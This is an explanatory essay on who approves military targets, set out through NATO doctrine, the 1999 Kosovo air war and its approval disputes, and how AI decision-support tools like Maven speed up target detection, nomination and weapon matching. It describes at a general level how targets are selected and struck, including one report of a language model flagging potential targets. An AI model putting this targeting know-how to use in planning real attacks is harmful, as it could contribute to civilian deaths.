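# Political approval of individual targets and delegated authority in AI-assisted warfare

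## Who decides what may be attacked, and what is political about the choice?

Targeting means choosing what an armed force will attack and matching a weapon or other means to it. In most democracies, officers do nearly all of this work under laws and orders from political leaders, the elected or appointed officials, such as a president or defence minister, who direct the armed forces. Sometimes those leaders also decide on an individual target before anyone attacks it, which is called per-target approval. More often they give a commander delegated authority, which is permission to approve attacks under stated conditions without asking again.

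During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, presidents and prime ministers reviewed some of the alliance's bombing targets one at a time. Software now helps military staffs prepare targets far faster than leaders could review them this way. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, cites claims that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Whether leaders lose anything important when they stop reviewing individual targets depends on what they were judging in those reviews, which is easier to see by examining a single target.

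### One bridge, from objective to assessment

A road bridge in an enemy country might carry both army supply trucks going to the front and farmers going to market. It might also be a few kilometres downriver from a neutral state's border.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) set out how officers should handle targeting. Both describe a six-phase targeting cycle that begins with a commander's objectives and ends with an assessment that informs the next cycle. In practice the phases overlap.

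A target should serve an objective, such as cutting off supplies to the enemy's southern army, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn officers against "simply servicing a list of targets". Someone might then nominate a bridge on the supply route. The nomination is only a proposal, and it can come from an air or land headquarters, an intelligence agency or, increasingly, a program that has flagged the traffic. Staff then open an electronic folder on the bridge and start adding imagery, coordinates and legal notes.

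Analysts next check the intelligence on the bridge. Its location is easy to establish, but its function is harder. They have to find out whether military trucks still use it, whether there is another crossing downstream, and how long repairs would take. If soldiers and civilians share the target, or a mistake about its function is likely, an American commander can ask the national intelligence agencies for a further opinion, a step called vetting. Vetting is optional because checking every target would overwhelm the agencies, and their opinion does not bind the commander.

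A military lawyer considers whether the bridge is a lawful target. The law of armed conflict lets an attacker aim only at military objectives, and forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. A bridge that carries army supplies will usually pass the first test. Allies disagree about doubtful cases. NATO presumes, where doubt remains, that an ordinarily civilian object is not contributing to military action, but the United States entered a formal reservation to that sentence, arguing that the law contains no such presumption. A hospital or an embassy would normally be on the no-strike list, the register of places and objects that forces may not attack. A separate list covers restricted targets, which are lawful to attack only under certain conditions, such as at a particular hour or with a particular weapon.

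Specialists then choose a weapon and produce a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm to civilians and civilian objects. The estimate for the same bridge differs greatly between noon and three in the morning, or between a large bomb and a small one. Casualty figures rest partly on population density tables, whose averages can miss a crowd that gathers once a week. NATO, which borrows the American method, treats the estimate as an aid to the commander's judgment of proportionality, not a replacement for it.

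If the commander approves, the bridge goes on a prioritized list, which in NATO is itself a formal order to attack. Planners assign aircraft. The crew must still break off if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Afterwards, analysts assess whether the span is down, whether the supplies have stopped, and whom the strike hurt. If the enemy starts running a ferry instead, someone will nominate the ferry landing as a target.

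### Who may approve

In NATO the power to approve comes down from governments in stages, and each stage carries limits.

| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| North Atlantic Council (representatives of the member governments) | Approves target sets, meaning broad kinds of target; the rules of engagement; and the permitted level of collateral damage. Rules on the most sensitive targets. |
| Supreme Allied Commander Europe | Selects the target sets to propose. Rules on targets beyond the task force commander's authority, or sends them on to the Council. |
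| Joint task force commander | Approves individual targets within those limits, and may delegate part of that power. |
| Air, land and sea commanders | Nominate targets, and approve attacks only within the authority they have received. |
| Each nation's representative | Can keep that nation's forces out of a strike. |

Under these rules, political leaders may never hear of the bridge. The Council approves sets of targets, such as "lines of communication", and a ceiling for civilian harm, and the task force commander makes the remaining decisions. The decision to attack the bridge goes to a higher level only if the estimated civilian harm exceeds the ceiling, if the bridge falls outside the approved sets, or if someone has marked it as sensitive.

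American doctrine similarly defines a sensitive target as one that warrants review by the president or the secretary of defense. The usual grounds, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are a high probability of collateral damage, diplomatic trouble (their example is a target near the territory of surrounding states), environmental harm, and hostile public opinion at home or abroad. The imaginary bridge, just downriver from a neutral frontier, could qualify on diplomatic grounds alone. Which targets get this review depends on how a commander's staff has written the criteria into the orders and on whether subordinates apply them honestly. For this reason, the political scientist Peter Feaver treats delegation as a monitoring problem, much like the one an employer has with a worker.

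The last row of the table is an allied nation's right to refuse to take part in a particular strike, which is nicknamed the red card. NATO's 2021 edition dropped the phrase "red card holder" but kept the right.

### Late targets and machines

The discussion so far has assumed there is time to plan. Deliberate targeting means attacking targets that staffs have planned in advance. Dynamic targeting means attacking targets that staffs find too late, or that change too late, for the normal planning cycle, usually within the current 24 hours. Buildings and vehicles can each fall into either category, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. In one of its examples, ground commanders plan to have a bridge destroyed at a set hour to trap an enemy column, but the column moves faster than expected and the bridge needs attention at once.

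The standards for intelligence and law do not change when time is short, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staffs may know a dynamic target in less detail when they attack it. They also distinguish "time-sensitive" from "sensitive" targets, though a target can be both. Political control is difficult in that case because a leader must decide and there is little time to do so. NATO addresses this by having the Council approve a table of time-sensitive targets beforehand.

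Software enters the targeting cycle in two ways. A decision-support system finds, ranks or matches targets and weapons for a person who then decides. According to RUSI, AI tools now help to fuse intelligence, identify and track objects, draft and compare courses of action, pair targets with weapons, estimate collateral damage and assess results. Such a system might report that 40 military trucks crossed the bridge last night and rank the bridge third on a list of nine crossings. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A drone that circles the bridge for an hour and dives on whatever its sensors classify as a military truck is an autonomous weapon. A missile that flies to the bridge's coordinates is not, however sophisticated its guidance, because a person chose the bridge.

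With a human "in the loop", a machine cannot attack until someone approves that attack. With a human "on the loop", the machine proceeds by itself under the supervision of a person who can step in to stop it. Several Western militaries avoid committing to either and require "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement. RUSI observes that this flexible standard stresses human judgment without demanding human control of every action.

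None of these phrases refers to political leaders. The human in the loop is normally an officer or an analyst. A person could approve every step of a strike that raises a question no minister has considered. Ministers could also set detailed terms for how an autonomous weapon operates. People often confuse arguments about the loop with arguments about political approval in public debate, and they shouldn't.

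### What is political about a bridge

Bombing near the neutral frontier risks escalation, because a bomb that falls wide or an aircraft that strays on its approach could bring another state into the war. Officers can estimate the chance of a miss, but how much risk of a wider war a country should run for one supply route is a different kind of question. The consequences would fall mostly on people outside the commander's area and responsibility.

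Allies may also have a say when a strike needs their bases or aircraft. Michael Short, the American general who commanded NATO's air campaign in 1999, described waiting each day for allied governments to accept or reject targets. If a refusal came after take-off, he cancelled the strike. By Short's account in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, France would not bomb a crossing nicknamed the "Rock-and-roll Bridge" or let anyone else bomb it, which goes well beyond a red card. Short found this maddening, but preserving the alliance may matter more than destroying a bridge, and that judgment belongs to the member governments.

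Civilian harm is a political question even though the law regulates it, because governments may set a lower limit than the law does. NATO allows its guidance to be stricter than the law but never looser. Short describes a strike on a bridge outside the Serbian city of Nis on a Saturday afternoon, a market day, with about twenty civilians on or near the span. The alliance's leaders then ruled that aircraft could bomb bridges only between ten at night and three in the morning. Short objected that a fixed five-hour window made his crews predictable and multiplied their danger by three, four or five. He gave no measurements to support those numbers, which are best read as an angry commander's guess. But he was right that the rule moved danger from people on the bridge to people in the aircraft. A commander can roughly estimate the size of that shift but has no special authority on how large it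 should be.

The remaining judgment is whether the strike fits the war's aim. If the plan ends with peacekeepers driving south, they will want the bridge, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff tell planners to allow for later reuse and reconstruction. If the aim is to bargain with the enemy's ruler, a standing bridge that he fears losing may be worth more than a ruined one. Officers are most likely to regard this judgment as their own. Short believed that the way to end the war was to strike what mattered to Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, and his circle, and that attacks on the Serbian army in Kosovo were irrelevant. He presented that as professional expertise, and some of it was. Yet a government that goes to war to stop an army from driving people out of their homes may reasonably want its aircraft to attack that army.

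### Huntington and Cohen

The classic case for leaving the bridge to the officers is *The Soldier and the State* (1957), by the American political scientist Samuel Huntington. He held that officership is a profession like medicine, with expertise that outsiders lack. Political leaders should set the ends of policy, and officers should choose the military means, stay out of politics and obey even when they think the policy unwise. Huntington called this arrangement objective civilian control. He argued that it would make armies both competent and obedient, since officers secure in their own sphere would have less reason to meddle in politics. He objected to leaders deciding matters that have no political content, and cited Hitler's interference in the movement of battalions late in the Second World War. Under Huntington's scheme, a president could therefore spare the bridge because of the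 neutral frontier but could not choose the bomb.

Short, speaking as an aggrieved commander, proposed a working version of the same division. Leaders would approve six sets of targets, including power grids and lines of communication, and put any individual objects they wanted left alone on a no-strike list. He could attack the rest. The scheme is attractive, but leaders would have to know in advance which bridges would turn out to matter.

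Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, disputed the whole division in *Supreme Command* (2002). He studied four successful war leaders, Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, and found that they pressed their generals about tactics, equipment and appointments as well as grand aims. He called this relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and repeatedly and the political leader has the last word. He objected to Huntington's analogy because surgeons broadly agree on how to take out an appendix, whereas generals disagree about how to win the war in front of them, and few of them have fought one like it before. A leader who defers to expertise must therefore first choose which expert to follow. Following Clausewitz, Cohen also thought that almost any military detail can become politically important.

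The leaders Cohen studied mostly questioned and prodded their commanders, and often gave way to a good answer, so his argument does not support presidents drawing up bombing lists. He rejected the popular view that civilian meddling lost the Vietnam War, and faulted Lyndon Johnson's administration for not examining its generals' strategy hard enough. The administration's close attention to targets did not correct that failure. An obvious objection is that a sample of four gifted leaders who won their wars favors Cohen's case, and that a mediocre leader's questions might do more harm than silence.

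Huntington and Cohen disagree less about the bridge than they first appear to. Huntington would let a leader forbid the strike on political grounds, and Cohen would let the commander choose the bomb once he had explained his choice. They differ on how the leader learns that political grounds exist. Huntington's leader must have foreseen them or rely on an officer to report them, while Cohen's looks for them. Looking takes time, and some of the four judgments need more of it than others. Before a war, allies can agree that bridges may be attacked, and a government can set its limit on civilian harm. But the frontier upriver and the Saturday market are specific to this bridge. Which of these judgments must political leaders make target by target?

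## What did political leaders approve in the Kosovo war, and what did they leave to commanders?

President Lyndon Johnson is the usual example of a leader picking targets. During Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, he met for lunch on many Tuesdays with his secretaries of state and defense and his national security adviser to review targets proposed by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For roughly the first two years, no general regularly attended. The group greatly feared that a badly chosen target would bring China or the Soviet Union into the war, so they tightly controlled strikes around Hanoi, the port of Haiphong and the Chinese border, and gave pilots more freedom to attack trucks and trains elsewhere. Many American officers concluded that politicians should never choose targets again. Thirty years later, some of those officers were generals in the Kosovo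 war and had to work with politicians who chose targets.

### From fifty targets to reserved categories

NATO's governments went to war on 24 March 1999 expecting to finish within days. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001), a study that the U.S. Air Force commissioned from the research institute RAND, describes a plan for two or three days of strikes on about 50 targets. The alliance's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, had told his planners that he would give them only 48 hours, because he believed the political leaders would not accept anything longer. Some NATO officials thought that Milosevic wanted a little bombing so that he could give way without trouble from Serbian ultranationalists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will NATO Be Able to Survive the War?* In their report to Congress, William Cohen, the American defense secretary, and Henry Shelton, the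 chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said they had been less confident and had warned allied leaders that a short operation might fail and that nobody should start one without being ready to escalate (Cohen and Shelton, 2000).

The first night's list of fifty targets was short enough for a president to read. Clinton, Cohen and Shelton went over it with special care, and allied leaders removed some targets because civilian buildings were too close. They approved other doubtful targets on condition that crews use a smaller bomb. By Lambeth's count, one in five of the laser-guided bombs that F-117 stealth aircraft dropped that night weighed 500 pounds instead of 2,000, which reduced both the danger to people nearby and the chance of destroying the target.

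The North Atlantic Council, then of 19 governments, decided when the war could widen. On 30 January it authorized NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, to order air strikes, and on 22 March it extended that authority to a broader range of operations. The first phase covered mainly air defenses. On 27 March, after ambassadors argued for more than eight hours, the Council let Clark move to a second phase, against more fixed targets in Serbia and against the Yugoslav forces in Kosovo. It never formally approved the third phase, which covered military targets throughout Yugoslavia, but Lambeth dates its tacit consent to 30 March. Because there was no formal vote, ambassadors who would have found it hard to vote for bombing Belgrade could avoid voting against it.

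In *Bombing by Committee*, a Washington Post investigation, Priest (1999) found that all 19 delegations on the Council gave Solana their proxy on sensitive targeting decisions in the first week. Solana took his cues from the United States, Britain and France, and was himself not yet convinced that NATO should escalate sharply. When Clark asked on the sixth day to strike the headquarters of the defense and interior ministries in Belgrade, NATO's political leaders refused, calling the idea premature.

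By the end of that week Clark had only 100 approved targets, and Serbian forces were still driving Kosovo's Albanians from their homes. He went back to the Council, which gave him blanket approval to attack air defenses, command and control, forces in the field and their sources of supply. He still had to submit more sensitive targets to Washington, London and Paris.

The rules on which targets counted as sensitive came out of a telephone call between Presidents Jacques Chirac and Bill Clinton. On 3 April Chirac watched the Yugoslav interior ministry explode and realized how far the war had moved from the one he had agreed to. He told Clinton that he wanted a say in all crucial decisions, alongside Clinton and the British prime minister. Clinton replied that approval was already too slow. He agreed to include Chirac but proposed that the three of them settle in advance which kinds of strike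 each could veto. The resulting arrangement, together with the Council's blanket approval, divided the targets roughly as follows.

| Target | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Tanks, vehicles and other moving targets | Short, the air commander |
| Air defenses, command and control, forces in the field, sources of supply | Clark |
| Anything in Montenegro | Chirac could veto |
| Targets for B-52 bombers flying from Britain | Prime Minister Tony Blair could veto |
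| Strikes that might cause high casualties or affect many civilians, such as those on the power grid, the telephone system or downtown Belgrade | Clinton, Blair and Chirac |
| A new category of target | North Atlantic Council |

The middle rows are reserved categories, the kinds of target that only political leaders may approve. Montenegro was a small republic within Yugoslavia whose democratic government was trying to stay out of the war, and bombing it might have pushed it in. The B-52s were Blair's concern because a British prime minister would have to answer for a raid launched from Britain. The casualty category had no numerical limit, at least in Priest's account, whereas American commands in later wars wrote explicit civilian-casualty thresholds into their orders.

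### Two accounts of who approved what

Participants later disagreed about how much these arrangements had left to commanders. Short said that senior leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin approved individual fixed targets, and that he could decide only on targets that moved. Cohen and Shelton told Congress that during the campaign NATO had delegated target approval to military commanders, and that higher political authorities had kept approval only for selected categories, such as downtown Belgrade, Montenegro and targets likely to involve high collateral damage.

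Both descriptions probably fit what the men giving them saw. Nominations came mostly from American intelligence analysts in England and went to planners in Belgium and Germany, who built a folder on each target. Lawyers checked the folder, a coordination board vetted it, and Admiral James Ellis, Short's immediate superior, reviewed it and sent it to Clark, who looked at every target himself before it came back down. From his operations center in Italy, Short saw fixed targets that someone far above him had already accepted or refused, and it mattered little to him whether that was a president or Clark acting under authority from the Council. The targets Short most wanted, in and around Belgrade, were also the most likely to fall into a reserved category. Cohen and Shelton sat near the top and would have known how much went ahead without them.

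The approval process was less orderly than the Pentagon described. Clark recalled having to telephone Solana at the last minute to plead for "target 183". Planners sometimes put targets into the next day's orders before anyone had approved them, then removed them if approval did not come. Ellis complained that a strike could stay in the orders simply because someone had failed to remove it. Cohen and Shelton were also defending a process in which they had taken part.

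Short's mention of Rome and Berlin is harder to reconcile with Lambeth's finding that only the American, British and French governments ever reviewed individual aim points. Italy and Germany had other ways to be heard, since their foreign ministers joined those of the United States, Britain and France in a conference call almost every day. When the Italian minister, Lamberto Dini, grew anxious about the pace of bombing, the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, would call the British and German ministers first and arrange for all of them to reassure him. Even the British foreign secretary, Robin Cook, once questioned strikes on power lines that served a large Belgrade hospital, and the others persuaded him to accept them. Lambeth also describes allies that would not approve a target, allies that would not let aircraft attack it from their soil, and allies that would not bomb it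 themselves but did not object to someone else doing so. Short could accept the last kind of refusal if he learned of it early enough to give the target to a country with a less restrictive reading of the law.

Short also said that the "British parliament" had to approve the targets of American aircraft based in Britain. He almost certainly meant the British government, because Priest reports that Blair claimed the veto, and the House of Commons could hardly have debated a bombing list without making it public. The two accounts also differ on the veto's scope. Short included the B-1 bombers and F-15E fighters based in Britain, while Priest mentioned only B-52s. Either the arrangement grew or one of them simplified it.

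American commanders planned strikes by B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft and cruise missiles through a separate national channel, and the Pentagon withheld details of hundreds of these missions from other NATO members because it feared leaks. Chirac could object to a target in Belgrade but might not learn which aircraft would hit it or when.

### What leaders did with particular targets

The fullest record of a political review concerns the 23-story headquarters of Milosevic's Socialist Party in Belgrade. Clinton, Blair and Chirac each received a document with a photograph of the building and a collateral damage rating of "Tier 3 – High". It estimated 50 to 100 casualties among government or party employees and, because planners expected the blast to reach nearby apartments, 250 "unintended" civilian casualties. The document did not count the party's staff as civilians, a doubtful classification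 for employees such as clerks.

Washington and London approved. The French hesitated because the building also housed television and radio studios, a fact missing from both estimates. A French diplomat told Priest that the idea of killing journalists had made his government very nervous. In mid-April Paris reluctantly agreed to strikes on Belgrade's two main television towers, one of which stood on top of the headquarters. On 12 April jets were on their way when the Pentagon heard that reporters were inside, and General Joseph Ralston, standing in for Shelton, ordered the jets to turn back. Clark pressed for a new date, but on 20 April the French said the matter needed more study. American officials argued that the building was an alternative command post for the regime and sent over videotapes of Serbian television's propaganda. Shelton said that persistence wore the French down.

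Four cruise missiles hit the building at 3:15 a.m. on 21 April. Two days later NATO also bombed the state television building, and the deaths that the French had worried about happened there. Yugoslav reports at the time counted 10 dead in the two attacks together, although later counts usually give 16 for the television building alone. Either figure is far below the 350 that leaders had accepted as a worst case. The French delay does not obviously explain the lower toll, because it apparently changed only the date of the attack. Offices are empty at that hour but apartments are full, so the estimate for the apartments was much too high.

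Leaders decided faster on Montenegro. NATO aircraft had hit targets there in the first nights of the war, before Chirac reserved the right to approve strikes there. In the second week of April the Yugoslav military began hiding helicopters and fighters in bunkers at an air base near the capital, Podgorica, and commanders suspected Milosevic of using the republic's neutrality as a shield. When Clark heard at a morning briefing that artillery in Montenegro was shelling northern Albania, he first shouted that they could forget the French, then promised to get their permission. Within hours he, Albright, Cohen and the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, were calling their counterparts in Paris. They had approval by the next morning, and on 15 April aircraft from an American carrier struck the base.

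The reservation had effects beyond a night's delay, however. *Friction and Operational Problems*, a chapter of Lambeth's book, cites General John Jumper, who commanded the U.S. Air Force in Europe, as saying that his side never obtained political clearance to attack the most troublesome early-warning radars in Montenegro. The Serbs therefore knew most of the time when a raid was coming. The political limit protected a neutral-minded republic but increased the risk to aircrews, and nobody seems to have put the trade-off to Chirac in those terms.

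French objections changed the weapon used against the electricity grid. American commanders and political leaders had wanted to attack the grid in the first week, but the French opposed it. The Americans proposed hitting transmission lines, which would take days or weeks to repair, and the French called that unacceptable. The Americans then offered a secret weapon, the CBU-94, which scatters spools of carbon-graphite thread over power installations and short-circuits them for a few hours. Shelton showed the French how it worked and told them what backup power the hospitals would have, but they still objected. The talks grew heated, and Ralston demanded to know what alternative the French had in mind. The French finally agreed.

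Before dawn on 3 May, graphite bombs cut off power to 70 percent of Yugoslavia, and most of it was restored within a day. Under Huntington's division of labor, officers choose the munition, but here that choice decided whether a hospital lost power for an evening or a fortnight, which was what the two governments were arguing about. The compromise lasted three weeks, until the French accepted heavier strikes that disabled the grid for days and disrupted the water supply. A skeptic could say that the graphite bombs only made the French more willing to accept attacks on the grid.

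France refused to let NATO strike the "Rock 'n' Roll" bridge over the Sava in Belgrade, where scores of Serbian volunteers stood as human shields. Shelton remembered the case as so obvious that there was no use in asking. Priest calls the bridge the only target France refused, but that leaves out the radars in Montenegro, which NATO never cleared, and any targets planners did not propose because they expected a refusal. Counting formal vetoes therefore understates the effect of having a veto.

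Leaders made a different sort of decision when they restricted attacks on a whole class of targets, bridges, after one attack went wrong. They confined these attacks to five hours of the night and ruled out market days, holidays and weekends. Short is the only source for this rule here, and he may have misremembered the incident behind it. He placed it near Nis on a Saturday around the fiftieth day, but his details, two F-16s dropping laser-guided bombs in daylight on a market day, closely resemble the attack on a bridge at Varvarin on Sunday 30 May, the sixty-eighth day. If that was the incident, the rule applied for little more than the last ten days of bombing.

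Planners also received an order from the "highest levels" to stop using cluster bombs after CNN carried a story about them. Short says that for the last ten days he could strike only targets with a low potential for collateral damage, whatever their effect on Milosevic. He attributed this to leaders who could no longer stand the sight of bodies. Another possible reason is that peace talks were under way by early June. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies Walk a Tightrope on Bombing* (1999) reported that some NATO officials were privately reluctant to inflict casualties with a settlement apparently so close. Casualties were harder to justify then than in April, because a settlement might have come soon without them.

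### The Chinese Embassy

On the night of 7 May an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese Embassy. The bomber's crew had good reason to believe the building was the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency. Priest reported three Chinese dead and more than 20 injured, while Lambeth reports four dead.

The mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy began with Clark's demand for more targets. When the war did not end quickly, he asked his staff for 5,000 candidates, then settled on 2,000 after they told him Serbia did not have that many. The CIA, which does not normally develop targets during a war, was asked to help. Its first nomination came from a division that worked on weapons proliferation and had no particular expertise in Yugoslavia or targeting. The officers there had the right street address for the arms agency, but when they tried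 to find the building on overhead imagery, they chose the wrong one, about a block away. Their 1992 map had been revised in 1997 but did not show that the embassy had moved to that site in 1996.

Several further checks should have caught that mistake before the bombing. Cohen and Shelton admitted that none of the military or intelligence databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location, and that the review process never detected the mistake. The checks looked independent, but they all relied on the same wrong information. A lawyer asked whether an arms agency was a military objective, and it was. Someone estimating civilian harm worked from the building in the folder. A person checking the no-strike list would have found the Chinese embassy listed at its old address across town.

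Review by more senior people did not prevent the embassy bombing. General Jean-Pierre Kelche, the French chief of defense staff, said he had not objected because he had been told the target was an arms store. A minister or president in his place would have done the same. The New York Times published Kelche's remark, and the American media-criticism group FAIR repeated it in *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*. Senior officials are suited to judging whether the alliance should attack a certain kind of building at a given place and time, but they assume that the target folder identifies the building correctly. That assumption failed again when a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran.

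The people who had doubts were junior. A midlevel CIA analyst who knew the intended target raised questions that nobody resolved, and staff at the American headquarters in Germany never passed their doubts up to senior officers. A telephone call from either would have been more useful than another high-level approval.

Some people, in China and elsewhere, concluded that the attack on the Chinese embassy was deliberate, and the British Observer and the Danish Politiken published a story saying so, citing unnamed European officials. Lambeth rejects the theory, mainly because the predictable damage to the alliance and to relations with China far outweighed any gain, and because such a secret would have leaked from Washington. A mistake also explains the facts better than a deliberate attack does.

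The bombing of the Chinese embassy caused a diplomatic crisis with Beijing and disrupted moves toward a settlement. Lambeth writes that political leaders then halted attacks on Belgrade for two weeks, but Priest thought the apparent pause was due more to a shortage of important targets left in the city. NATO officials announced an "iron-clad" requirement that people with first-hand knowledge of a target review it. On the first day after bombing of Belgrade resumed, aircraft damaged the Libyan embassy, the residences of three ambassadors and a hospital, where four civilians died.

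### Was Short right?

Short believed that political review made the war longer. In October 1999 he told a Senate committee that France's repeated vetoes might have prolonged the campaign and that Washington should have put pressure on France (Tully 1999). The campaign certainly started slowly. In the first weeks NATO flew about 50 strike sorties a night, compared with about a thousand a day in the 1991 Gulf War, and it took 12 days to fly as many as the Gulf coalition had flown in 12 hours.

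But several things slowed the campaign at the same time. NATO began with 430 aircraft, less than a quarter of the Gulf coalition's number. Clouds left only four of the first nine days fit for laser-guided bombs, and on a typical night more than half of the strike aircraft returned without using their weapons. Because NATO had planned for a three-day war, it had no orderly system for developing targets until late April. Short's own side also caused some delay. Pilots needed permission from the military operations center to attack air-defense sites that appeared suddenly, and they lost many chances while waiting.

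Generals also disagreed among themselves. Clark insisted on sending most of the strike sorties against Serbian troops in Kosovo, which Short considered a waste. Lambeth's harshest evidence is about military staffs. Officers told him that staffs picked targets because they were already approved, without asking what destroying them would accomplish. A retired captain who had run the Pentagon's main center for that kind of analysis said that planners used the political limits as an excuse for not doing it. Short complained that politicians picked the wrong targets and made victory a matter of "happenstance", but a general came up with the drive for 2,000 targets, which included the embassy nomination.

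Political review was not the main protection for civilians. On 14 April an American pilot struck a convoy, killing dozens of refugees. The convoy was a moving target, so the decision was Short's and not the political leaders'. Short watched the tape five times before he could see tractors and wagons instead of military trucks. Other civilians died when weapons went astray. Estimates at the time ranged from about 500 to 1,000 civilian deaths, many of them caused by errors that nobody could have reviewed in advance. Leaders' decisions affected the harm that planners expected, and nobody can count the people who survived because a target was removed from the list or a smaller bomb was used.

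After the embassy bombing, Clark asked allied ambassadors to give him targets and no-strike areas, which was close to Short's scheme of approved target sets and a no-strike list. Clark had held blanket authority over several classes of target since early April, so NATO already had about half of that scheme. Short wanted the same freedom over power grids and everything else the three leaders had reserved for themselves.

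Short's scheme would have worked well for the "Rock 'n' Roll" bridge. It would not have prevented the bombing of the Chinese Embassy, because the no-strike list had the wrong address for the embassy. It would also have worked badly for the power grid. France would have rejected "power grids" as a category in March, and the decision to use graphite bombs came out of weeks of negotiation over one system and the effects on the hospitals it supplied. A better version would let leaders approve a set of targets with a limit on the effect, such as no outage longer than a day, but Short did not propose that and would probably have disliked it.

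The strongest argument for the reviews is that they helped keep NATO united. Cohen and Shelton made this argument, saying that reserving sensitive targets for review kept governments informed. They added that the United States could not have fought the war without allied bases, airspace and support. Because they were writing an official report, they had reason to flatter the allies. Lambeth had less reason to do so, since he was writing for the Air Force and thought that most civilian leaders on both sides of the Atlantic had failed to give the military a sound strategy. Yet he conceded that gradual escalation was the only course that seemed politically workable at the time. Milosevic had evidently counted on dividing NATO. When Chirac hinted during the April dispute that he might attend only part of NATO's Washington summit, Clinton told him that leaving early would look like disunity and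 encourage Milosevic.

Short argued that the United States had all the leverage before the first bomb fell, because NATO could not fight without it, and should have dictated terms then, as it had in 1991. Perhaps it could have, but France had the second-largest air contingent in the operation, which grew from 60 aircraft to 100. Allies would also have had to keep accepting those terms after the bombing of a refugee convoy and the Chinese embassy, and through a campaign that lasted 78 days when governments had agreed to three. France would probably not have stayed in to the end if its president had learned of each new escalation from television. Sharing the target lists did risk leaks. In the third week cruise missiles hit two interior ministry buildings that had been full of employees a day earlier, and Clark later said that at least one ally had leaked secret targeting information to the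 Yugoslavs.

The alliance needed Chirac, Blair and Clinton to have a real say over the strikes they would have to defend at home. It did not need them to review everything, and after the first week they no longer did. The negotiated cases still took a lot of work. Podgorica, the quickest, took a night and the personal attention of NATO's supreme commander, two American cabinet members and the national security adviser. The party headquarters took more than a week from the first aborted attack, and agreement on the power grid took about five weeks.

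## Which steps of choosing a target has AI made faster, and by how much?

Governments spent most of those weeks arguing with each other, which software does not speed up. But before a president saw a target folder, analysts had to find the building, gather what several agencies knew about it, estimate who would die and choose a weapon. AI has sped up this staff work more than any other part of the targeting cycle. Approval has become faster too, but mostly because political leaders changed the rules on who may give it.

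### One program instead of nine

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence. Google, an early partner, left the next year after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The project's main product is now the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that gathers intelligence onto one map and lets staff plan a strike from it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents among the data a targeting decision may need. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Sixteen months later it had more than 100,000, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

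In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, an image-recognition model draws a yellow box around each object in a video feed that resembles a target. A user selects one, and the program lists the aircraft and weapons within reach, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user picks from the list, orders the strike and watches the result on another feed. CNN reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staffs used to need "eight or nine systems" for this, with people moving each detection from one to the next by hand (Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

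### Finding, nominating and ranking

AI has probably sped up detection the most, though nobody can say how long detection used to take, because staffs often left it undone. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock with no one watching. General Joseph Votel, who ran Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said his staff left much of its information "on the floor" for lack of analysts (Schogol, 2026, *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*). CSIS repeats an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery. That figure exaggerates the time saved, since no army would have asked anyone to look at all of it.

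The models' accuracy also depends on conditions. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a Georgetown University study, soldiers said that one detection algorithm got worse when the weather changed. They noticed and had the developers adjust it.

Nominating targets used to be slow because collecting the data took so long. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said that people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. His figures are a guess, but they give a rough ceiling on how much AI could speed up nomination. If software did all the collecting and analysts spent as long as before analyzing each target, they could prepare about 33 times as many. They could also prepare the same number and spend far longer on each. The choice depends on how many targets commanders want.

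Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were added to this step later. A former technology chief for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and suggest courses of action. According to Lyngaas's sources, Anthropic's model Claude flagged potential targets for commanders in the Iran war. An unnamed official at the American agency that analyzes satellite imagery told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together they would make a fiftyfold gain, but without a starting point or a description of what the official timed, the figures are little more than an insider's impression. After Anthropic refused to drop its terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop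 using its models within six months, so Claude may not remain in use.

There is less public evidence on ranking targets. CSIS describes an algorithm that ranks aircraft and weapons for a given target, not targets by what destroying them would achieve. A program can count the trucks on nine bridges, but deciding whether leaving all nine standing would better serve the war requires a judgment about the war's aims.

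### Weapons and civilian harm

Software is well suited to matching weapons to targets because distance, fuel and availability are all measurable. Cogbill, an officer in the army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven, told C4ISRNET in 2024 that his corps could pass a target along in under a minute.

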